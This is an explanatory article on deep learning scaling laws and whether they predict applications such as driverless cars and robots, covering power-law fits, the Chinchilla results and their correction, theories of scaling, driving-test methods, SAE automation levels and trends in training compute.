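# Deep learning scaling and the applications expected to follow from it: self-driving cars, robots and the record of predictions

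## Scaling, and the steps between a larger model and a working product

In deep learning, scaling means increasing the data, model size or computing power that developers use to train or run a system. When developers have increased all three, errors have tended to shrink, often along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. Many engineers, investors and forecasters therefore expect further scaling to bring applications that do not yet work well enough for general use, above all driverless cars and general-purpose robots. That expectation depends on separate predictions about money and chips, error rates, skill at particular tasks, and what customers and regulators will accept.

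### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image or codes for the words of a sentence, and passes them through layers of simple connected units to produce a prediction. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a network's size is usually measured by how many it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers pick out edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The model learns these features during training, without a programmer specifying them.

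Training starts from more or less random parameters. The training software feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this billions of times. The number that measures the error is called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word or piece of a word. Many driving models learn by imitation, copying recorded human actions, and their loss measures how far the predicted path is from the one the human driver took.

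Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each data item, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion words therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

Developers train large models in two phases. In pretraining, they train the model on a huge and varied body of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks or behaviour, with much less computing power but much more human labour. One form of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

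### A power law in numbers

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, parameters or compute. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Phillip Isola began with a simple case in which loss is proportional to 1/D, where D is the amount of data, so doubling the data halves the loss. Language models improve far more slowly. In 2020, OpenAI researchers measured an exponent of about 0.1 for text, which makes loss roughly proportional to D^(−0.1).

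A model with a loss of 4.0 after training on one billion words would have a loss of 4.0 × 2^−0.1, or about 3.73, after two billion words and about 3.18 after ten billion. Progress of this kind is predictable but very expensive, because halving the loss to 2.0 requires doubling the data ten times, to 1,024 billion words.

The loss also cannot fall to zero. Text and traffic are partly unpredictable, so some loss, called the irreducible loss, will remain however large the model becomes. If it made up 1.5 of the 4.0 in the example, a thousandfold increase in data would halve only the other 2.5, and the total would fall to 2.75. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, described the typical curve as a stretch near random guessing, then the power law, then a plateau at the irreducible loss.

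There is no generally accepted derivation of these laws from first principles. Isola acknowledged that researchers plotted their measurements and the points happened to fall on a straight line when both axes were logarithmic. Extrapolating from such a line is reliable only if the line continues beyond the measured range.

### Four claims

Isola also offered a hypothetical that holds the whole expectation in miniature. A developer who needs 99 per cent on some assessment of a driverless car might use a scaling law to find the scale that reaches it, and tell regulators which year to plan for. Getting from the scaling law to a car on the road in that year takes four claims:

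1. Data, model size and compute will keep growing.
2. Loss will then keep falling.
3. Lower loss will bring better performance on the task.
4. Better performance will bring deployment.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. A chip shortage could stop the growth even if the scaling law is sound. A model's loss could keep falling while its answers to medical questions stopped improving. A robot could fold laundry well in every trial and still cost more than households will pay. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about 41 per cent.

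The applications people most often expect from scaling require different improvements. Driverless cars would have to handle rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, so reliably that nobody needs to supervise them. General-purpose robots would have to handle unfamiliar objects in rooms that haven't been set up for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed household work among the things general-purpose AI could not do. Coding models would have to complete larger and vaguer projects and leave fewer mistakes for a person to find. Medical imaging systems would have to stay accurate on scanners and patients unlike those in their training data, and cover everything a radiologist looks for in a scan. Weather models would have to give useful forecasts further ahead and better predict extremes, which are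 by definition rare in the records.

Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the next. Records of large training runs, and of the chips, power and money behind them, are evidence about growth. Experiments that train many models of different sizes are evidence about loss. Only tests of the task itself measure performance, and only observation of systems in service gives direct evidence about deployment, including how many customers use them, where, and with how much human help. Dated promises and expert surveys record what informed people believed about all of these together. When a promised product fails to arrive, we cannot tell from that alone which claim was wrong.

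### Growth and falling loss

Model size, data and computing power have to grow together. Isola's curves for small models flatten out as the data increase, because small models lack the capacity to use the extra data. Too little data similarly limits a developer with plenty of chips. Text was easy to gather because it was already on the web. There is no comparable supply of recordings of robots handling objects, so someone has to make them.

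The best public evidence on loss in the largest models dates from November 2026, when OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

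Loss is still falling, at least for code, but it is harder to tell whether scaling explains the fall. Under a power law, steady growth in compute yields smaller and smaller absolute drops, so a sudden steepening suggests that compute grew faster, that methods improved, or both. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate some of these causes in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They paired each year's public training recipe with each year's public data set, from 2019 to 2025, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, far fewer than commercial training runs, so the ratio may not carry over to frontier models. Still, people who credit all past progress to size will overestimate what larger models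 can achieve without other improvements.

### Lower loss and better performance

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most direct case for this link in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. On that view, a model's loss tracks its intelligence. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, agreed in part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

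That omission is large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Such gains help applications, but because they occurred without a fall in pretraining loss, they make it harder to predict from a loss curve when those applications will arrive.

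Performance on individual tasks is less predictable than overall scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of molecules, where loss fell with scale but performance varied widely from task to task.

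*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, seems more encouraging. It builds on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size or design, provided that the pretraining data stay the same. The two results are compatible. Models with equal loss can have equal abilities even if ability rises in jumps as loss falls, and the condition about data is restrictive because developers frequently change their data. Villalobos adds that pretraining loss predicts performance reasonably well on later tasks that resemble the pretraining task but poorly on those that differ substantially, which matters for cars and robots.

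The measured performance of machines that move also depends heavily on the type of test. An open-loop test compares a model's predicted actions with recorded ones. A closed-loop test lets the model act, in a simulator or on a real road, so that each action changes the situation that follows. Suppose a driving model steers ten centimetres too far left in every second of a long bend. In an open-loop test, the recording puts the car back on the human driver's line each time, so the test shows only a series of ten-centimetre errors. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and after twelve seconds the car is more than a metre off course. The careful drivers in the training data seldom reached that position, so the model's next predictions are likely to be worse.

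The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or the ability to recover. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls closed-loop testing the more faithful measure of driving quality, but for safety researchers mostly do it in simulators, so it remains unclear how well the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

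*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from open-loop tests, which use recorded drives, with results from closed-loop tests, in which the system drives in a simulator. Across seven driving systems, the distance between predicted and recorded paths had no significant correlation with driving scores in the simulator. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop measure ignores that distance and checks for problems such as collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Its ranking of eight systems correlated at 0.90 with the simulator's ranking. Eight is a small sample, and one very cautious system fell from third place to fifth because the simulator penalises slow driving. These results suggest that open-loop scores can be informative if they measure the right things,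 but a small distance error alone is weak evidence that a car can drive.

### Better performance and deployment

Deployment here means that customers regularly use a system for real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly, for making a system available for its intended use, including use inside the developer's own company. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness in practice. For example, AI systems diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians did in some simulated cases, but lacked the reliability and consistency that clinics need. Price, law, insurance and public trust, which a loss curve does not measure, can also hold a product back.

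Four stages lie between a first success and a product that anyone can have:

- A demonstration, in which the developer shows the system doing the task at a time and place of its own choosing. One success gives almost no information about the failure rate.
- A supervised product, which customers use while a person watches and corrects it. Driver-assistance features belong here, and so do coding tools whose users review every change.
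- A service limited to certain places, which works without a supervisor inside a set area or set conditions. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver responsible for driving, have reached this stage in a number of cities.
- General availability, when customers can get the system almost anywhere they would want to use it.

Only the demonstration involves no deployment at all, but people who score predictions often confuse the stages. A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" is true if a filmed trip counts, arguable if a small service in one suburb counts, and false if an ordinary buyer must be able to own one. The stages also require very different levels of performance. A system that needs correction once every 1,000 miles may satisfy an attentive driver, but in a taxi fleet that covers 100,000 miles a day with nobody at the wheel, it would fail 100 times a day.

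*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, provides a standard vocabulary for cars. It sorts driving features into six levels according to who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | At most warns or steps in for a moment | Drives | Not applicable |
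| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Within set limits |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects | Within set limits |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving | Takes over on request | Within set limits |
| 4, high | Does all the driving and deals with its own failures | Rides as a passenger | Within set limits |
| 5, full | Same as Level 4 | Rides as a passenger | Wherever a typically skilled driver could manage |

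The set limits are the feature's operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours the manufacturer designed it for. *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, because a driver may switch a feature off or drive where it does not work.

The manufacturer sets a vehicle's automation level by deciding which duties fall to the person, so road tests cannot establish the level, and a higher level does not mean a better system. SAE International points out that shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. An announcement of "Level 4" therefore means little unless the company also says where and in what conditions the system operates.

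The commercially important step is from Level 2 to Level 4, where unsupervised driving begins and nobody in or near the car has to watch the road and take over. People may still help from a distance, either by driving the vehicle themselves (remote driving) or by advising it when it is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed, while it continues to drive itself (remote assistance). An interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) ranks the addition of these two terms among the more important changes in that year's revision. Remote help also affects costs, because a fleet that needs one helper for every two cars saves far less on labour than a fleet that needs one for every hundred, though both may operate at Level 4.

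## Experiments on text, images and speech

The expectation that larger models will keep improving goes back to a few controlled experiments from 2017 to 2022. The models in them were tiny compared with current ones, but the experiments are still the clearest evidence that loss falls as data, model size and compute grow, because the researchers trained many models and changed one quantity at a time. Few developers could afford to do that with their largest models, which they usually train only once.

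### Four fields and one kind of curve

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They split each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, starting from about a thousandth of the data. For each portion they looked for the model size that made the fewest errors on examples kept out of training. The work took about 50 years of processor time. Error fell as a power law of the amount of data in all four fields, but at very different rates.

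| Field | What counts as error | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong words or word pieces | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Language, by character | Loss | −0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
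| Language, by word | Loss | −0.066 | 4% | 36,000 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents, assuming no irreducible error. The rows are not strictly comparable because they use different measures of error. When Hestness and colleagues allowed the image models five guesses per picture instead of one, the exponent changed from −0.309 to −0.488. But the choice of measure is unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one between nine times the data and 36,000 times.

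Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, so real models learned more slowly from added data than expected. Two quite different kinds of word model had almost the same exponent. A better design lowered the whole error curve by a fixed proportion, but reducing the error further still took the same multiple of data as before.

Some of the curves departed from a power law. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours, because they had run out of capacity. The largest runs in several fields also landed somewhat above the power-law line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training large models, and more tuning did bring the word models' results back to the line or just above it. Their explanation is reasonable, but the results would have looked much the same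 if the power law had been starting to fail.

### Language models and the cost of small exponents

Three years later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied model size and compute as well as data. They used transformers, the network design behind most current language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their data sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Loss followed a power law in each quantity as long as the other two were plentiful. The exponent was 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute.

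At the data exponent of 0.095, which the earlier example rounded to 0.1, doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6 per cent, and halving the loss requires almost 1,500 times as much data. Halving the loss by increasing model size alone requires about 9,000 times as many parameters. Halving it by increasing compute requires about a million times as much, even when the developer divides the compute in the best way between model size and data. These figures are long extrapolations, since a 1,500-fold increase in data is more than the whole range that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

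Within that range, changing the proportions of a network by a factor of 40, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide, changed the loss by only a few per cent if the number of parameters stayed the same. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell along with loss on the training source, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. The researchers saw no flattening at the upper end of the range, though they expected it eventually.

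### Dividing a compute budget

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and trained most of the large models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

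For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that the earlier advice was wrong and that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments the software makes to the parameters. Software normally shrinks these adjustments during a run, and the final small ones lower the loss considerably. The 2020 team had used the same schedule for every run and read off the loss along the way. A model measured a tenth of the way through a long schedule has not yet had its small adjustments, so it looks worse than a model whose schedule was planned to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they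 could be, and spending extra compute on size seem better. The 2020 models were also mostly small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and loss curves slightly at larger scales.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had used about the same compute to train its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests and needed less compute to run.

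They also proposed a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable text is even to an ideal model. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

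The published constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a figure, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team had trained Chinchilla on 20. One of the original authors explained what had happened: the team had averaged the errors where it should have summed them, and the fitting software had stopped too early as a result. Rounding the constants for publication had made things worse. The corrected version is

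L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods in the 2022 paper.

For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10^10 and D is 1.4 × 10^12. The size penalty is 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478, or about 0.081, and the data penalty is 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658, or about 0.075. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.817 gives a total of about 1.97. A model with Gopher's size and data would have a smaller size penalty, 0.050, but a much larger data penalty, 0.132, for a total of 2.00, so the formula reproduces the smaller model's advantage.

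If a developer spends a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, on ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the loss falls from 1.97 to 1.89. This cuts the total loss by about 4 per cent, but the part that scaling can remove by 56 per cent. The developer has to test what the model can do to find out which percentage matters.

The removable part of the loss is uncertain. The original constants put Chinchilla 0.23 above the irreducible loss. Correcting a curve-fitting mistake reduced that gap to 0.16, so the original estimate of the remaining room for improvement was too high by almost half.

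The exponents of about 0.35 are much larger than those from 2020, mostly because the 2020 formulas left out the constant E. For a model so large that its size is no constraint, the corrected formula behaves near one billion tokens like a plain power law with an exponent of about 0.14. The equivalent exponent falls to 0.07 near ten billion tokens and 0.015 near 1.4 trillion. The corrected and 2020 formulas are hard to tell apart over the range tested in 2020. Far beyond that range, doubling the data cuts the total loss by about 1 per cent under the corrected formula, compared with 6 per cent under the 2020 ones.

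The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget. The rule does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text than it recommends. This makes training less efficient but the model cheaper to run.

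### Using the same data more than once

All of this assumes a supply of fresh data. When it runs out, a developer can train on the same data again, and each further pass is worth less than the one before. Muennighoff and colleagues put this into a formula in 2023, which Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, restate and test. It replaces D with an effective amount of data:

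effective data = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−R/r))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and r is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Suppose r is 10 and a developer has one trillion unique tokens. Two passes count as 1.95 trillion unique tokens, so the first repeat is nearly as good as new text. Ten passes count as about 6.9 trillion, and the total can't exceed 11 trillion however many passes are made.

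In the formula, repeating data can become useless but never harmful, whereas real models can overfit, meaning that they memorise their training examples and get worse on new ones. Caballero and colleagues added a term for overfitting and compared the two formulas on held-back runs from those Muennighoff's team had released. The older formula's typical error was about 6 per cent, and the new one's was about 0.8 per cent. Developers with plenty of web text can mostly avoid overfitting from repeated data, but those who must record their own data, as in robotics, have more reason to reuse it.

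### Why power laws appear

Several competing explanations make the same predictions about most of the curves already measured, so researchers have to compare their other implications to tell them apart.

One explanation of scaling laws starts from the dimension of the data. Photographs of a teapot on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but they differ only in the teapot's angle, so they form a one-dimensional set. If a lamp lighting the teapot can also move along a rail, the set has two dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides such a set into small regions and uses a simple approximation in each. If the set has dimension d, halving the width of the regions multiplies their number by 2^d, and the number of parameters, N, by about the same factor. For common types of network, the loss is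 proportional to the fourth power of the width, so halving the width also cuts the loss to a sixteenth. The loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d).

Researchers can check this by estimating the dimension d separately, from the distances between neighbouring data points inside a trained network. The match was good for small networks that learned to copy other networks, but poor for language. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This doesn't refute their argument, which strictly gives only a lower limit for the exponent, but a theory that can be this far off is of little help in forecasting language models.

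Another explanation is that models learn separate skills in order of how often they are useful. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) called these skills quanta in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. One example is continuing a numbered list. They assumed that the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). If a model has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones and adds up to a total proportional to n^−α. A larger model has room for more skills, so loss falls as a power law of model size with exponent α. A larger dataset contains enough examples of more skills, so loss also falls as a power law of dataset size, with exponent α/(α+1).

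The evidence from real language models is suggestive at best. The exponent for size in one family of models implied that skill frequencies should fall with a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of a small model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, and the group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so a wide range of slopes would have agreed with the theory. Their theory also requires the exponent for data to be smaller than the one for size, but the 2020 experiments found 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size, a mismatch that better sorting could not have fixed.

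Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, generalised the idea of a long tail of ever rarer patterns. In their framework, the 2020 and 2022 recommendations for dividing compute are both correct, each when a different resource is scarce. This is mathematically neat, but it fits poorly with the finding that the 2020 recommendation came partly from a badly chosen schedule.

The most impressive test so far concerns data alone. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. A model needs a lot of data to detect weak relations, so more data lets it use words further back. They measured how fast the relations weaken with distance (an exponent β, unrelated to the β above) and how fast the next word becomes more predictable as more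 of the preceding text is known (an exponent γ). From these they predicted that the exponent for data would be γ/(2β). They fitted nothing in this formula to the loss curves, yet it agreed well with the curves of models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. However, the models and data sets were small, and they had to assume that a network quickly learns everything within the distance it can use.

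In all of these accounts except the one based on dimension, power laws in the data produce the power law in the loss. Newer theories hold that the loss can follow a power law without them. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) traces the power law to softmax, the step in which a network turns its scores into probabilities. When the right answer is nearly certain, the corrections that drive learning become very small, and in simple models the loss then falls with an exponent of one third. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) extends this into the bold hypothesis that changes in the data or the network's design alter the constants in the formula but not the exponents. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are close to one third. If the hypothesis is right, developers can reach a given loss with less computation by choosing better data, as in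 the experiments on training recipes described earlier, but they cannot make the loss fall with a larger exponent.

None of these theories guarantees that a given curve will continue. Sharma and Kaplan wrote that theirs could end if the data run out, if only noise remains, or if further progress depends on subtle features of the data that smaller models could ignore. If models learn skills in order of frequency, the curve continues only while the frequencies of skills that no model has yet learned follow the same pattern, and nobody has measured those frequencies. The theories explain why it is reasonable to expect a power law, but where it ends has to be found by experiment.

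### How far a fitted curve reaches

Forecasters usually extend a fitted curve without using theory, but many curves fit the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. At that scale, equally good curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

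Part of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard method had often missed the best available fit. But even nearly perfect fits can differ widely. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute needed to reach the target. If compute grew fourfold a year, the predicted dates for reaching it would be about three years apart. A forecast that gives only one fitted line, and not the others that fit as well, does not show this uncertainty. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many also left out details needed to repeat the fit.

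More flexible formulas can improve predictions. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* presents a formula that lets the slope change at certain points and covers model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate together. Caballero and colleagues fitted it to smaller runs and predicted larger ones. It gave the best predictions on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Simplified versions of it were best on the rest, and the Chinchilla formula and its extension for repeated data were best on none. The predictions covered scores on practical tests as well as loss, which makes the result more relevant to applications than most. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a simpler change to the Chinchilla formula, which reduced the error on distant predictions from 9.8 to 1.6 for one selection of training runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 for a fuller selection from the same source.

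Caballero and colleagues also tested the limit of their method on a puzzle where a network makes no visible progress for hundreds of training steps and then improves quickly. Their formula could predict the improvement only from measurements close enough to the turning point. This was still true in a simulation with all the noise removed, as if they had averaged an infinite number of runs. The method therefore cannot predict a bend in the curve far beyond the largest model tested.

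### From loss to ability

Even if a curve did continue, it would describe only loss. Nearly all of these experiments were also open-loop tests, in which the models only predicted recorded text, labels or speech. That is close to the actual task in speech recognition and translation, but not in writing software or steering a car.

There is some evidence that lower loss is linked to better performance on tasks. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. But this is only one comparison, and in the re-examination described earlier, performance on most of the language tasks did not improve steadily as loss fell.

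One reason is that loss is an average. Michaud and colleagues looked at individual predictions by a family of open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and found that most had a loss near zero, while a minority of hard ones made up most of the average. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on that token from 10 bits to zero. The average falls by 0.00001 bits, which is too little to see on any curve in this section. If models learn common things first, the rare events that driverless cars must handle are among the last things the models learn and the hardest to find in the average.

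Averages are also at issue in a dispute over abilities that appear suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues documented tasks on which small language models failed almost completely and larger ones succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps were artefacts of the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time will succeed on 0.1 per cent of attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds on 11 per cent of attempts, at 90 per cent on 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent on 90 per cent. Gradual improvement at each step therefore produces a score for whole answers that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

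Michaud and colleagues showed that a smooth average can also conceal real jumps. They built an artificial task from 500 small puzzles, some far more common than others. Networks went from failing a puzzle to solving it at a fairly definite scale, yet the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law. In real language models, they found that loss fell abruptly at a certain model size for some words and gradually for many more. They had not repeated the training runs, so they allowed that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, and they conceded that a gradual process might be the simpler explanation overall. More recent work tends to support hidden jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites an experiment by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which sorting examples into groups revealed breakthroughs that the average had concealed.

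Some sudden jumps in test results probably come from the scoring, and others from a model learning a skill all at once. A developer can predict the first kind by measuring the individual steps in smaller models, but smaller models show no sign of the second. For such skills, Michaud and colleagues suggested estimating how often the skill would be useful in the training data and using that to work out the scale at which a model should learn it, but they did not make such a forecast.

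Even if a jump in performance is an artefact of scoring, it can matter for products, because customers tend to judge by the strict score, which counts only a finished task. A robot that gets nine of the ten steps of loading a dishwasher right has probably not loaded the dishwasher, so slow and steady progress on the steps can leave it useless for years and then make it useful quite quickly.

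## The record of large training runs

Commercial developers have extended the same curves to much larger models, but without controlled experiments. They change size, data, methods and post-training together and publish little about any of them. Their record shows fairly well whether inputs have kept growing and whether ability has grown with them, but it is a poor guide to which input caused the gains.

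### Compute, money and electricity

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released 28 months later, took about 5 × 10^26. That works out to a fourfold increase a year. Companies seldom publish these numbers, so Epoch AI infers many of them from reports of how many chips a developer used and for how long.

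Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the largest runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading system had doubled every nine months, and its price and power demand every year. In March 2025 that system was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. If these trends held until 2030, the leading system that year would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts.

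Spending was still climbing in late 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that November, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua (2026) in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That total includes sales of chips for running models for customers as well as for training.

Developers also get more out of each operation. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, a roughly three- to fourfold improvement a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies training compute by the gain from better methods and calls the product effective compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows more than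 13-fold.

The two factors are not fully separate, even though they are multiplied here, because some methods produce large gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. This is one reason to be careful with the 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes that Patel and Han measured on small models. They think the recipes mattered mainly because they kept very large runs from breaking down.

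### The dispute over pretraining

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. A month later, at the NeurIPS research conference, he predicted that pretraining in its current form would end. He argued that computing power would keep growing but that there is only one internet, whose text he compared to a fossil fuel.

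GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to prove him right. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025.

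Much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from what people compared it with. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release, and GPT-4.5, the product of a very large pretraining run, scored 138 two years later. That is about 6 points a year, the usual pace for models that answer without first reasoning at length. But OpenAI's o1, which does reason first, had already reached 143. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which doesn't, had reached 136 and was much cheaper than GPT-4.5, whose price few customers wanted to pay.

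### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

By then developers had found two other uses for compute. One was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as a calculation or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps and to try another approach when the first one fails.

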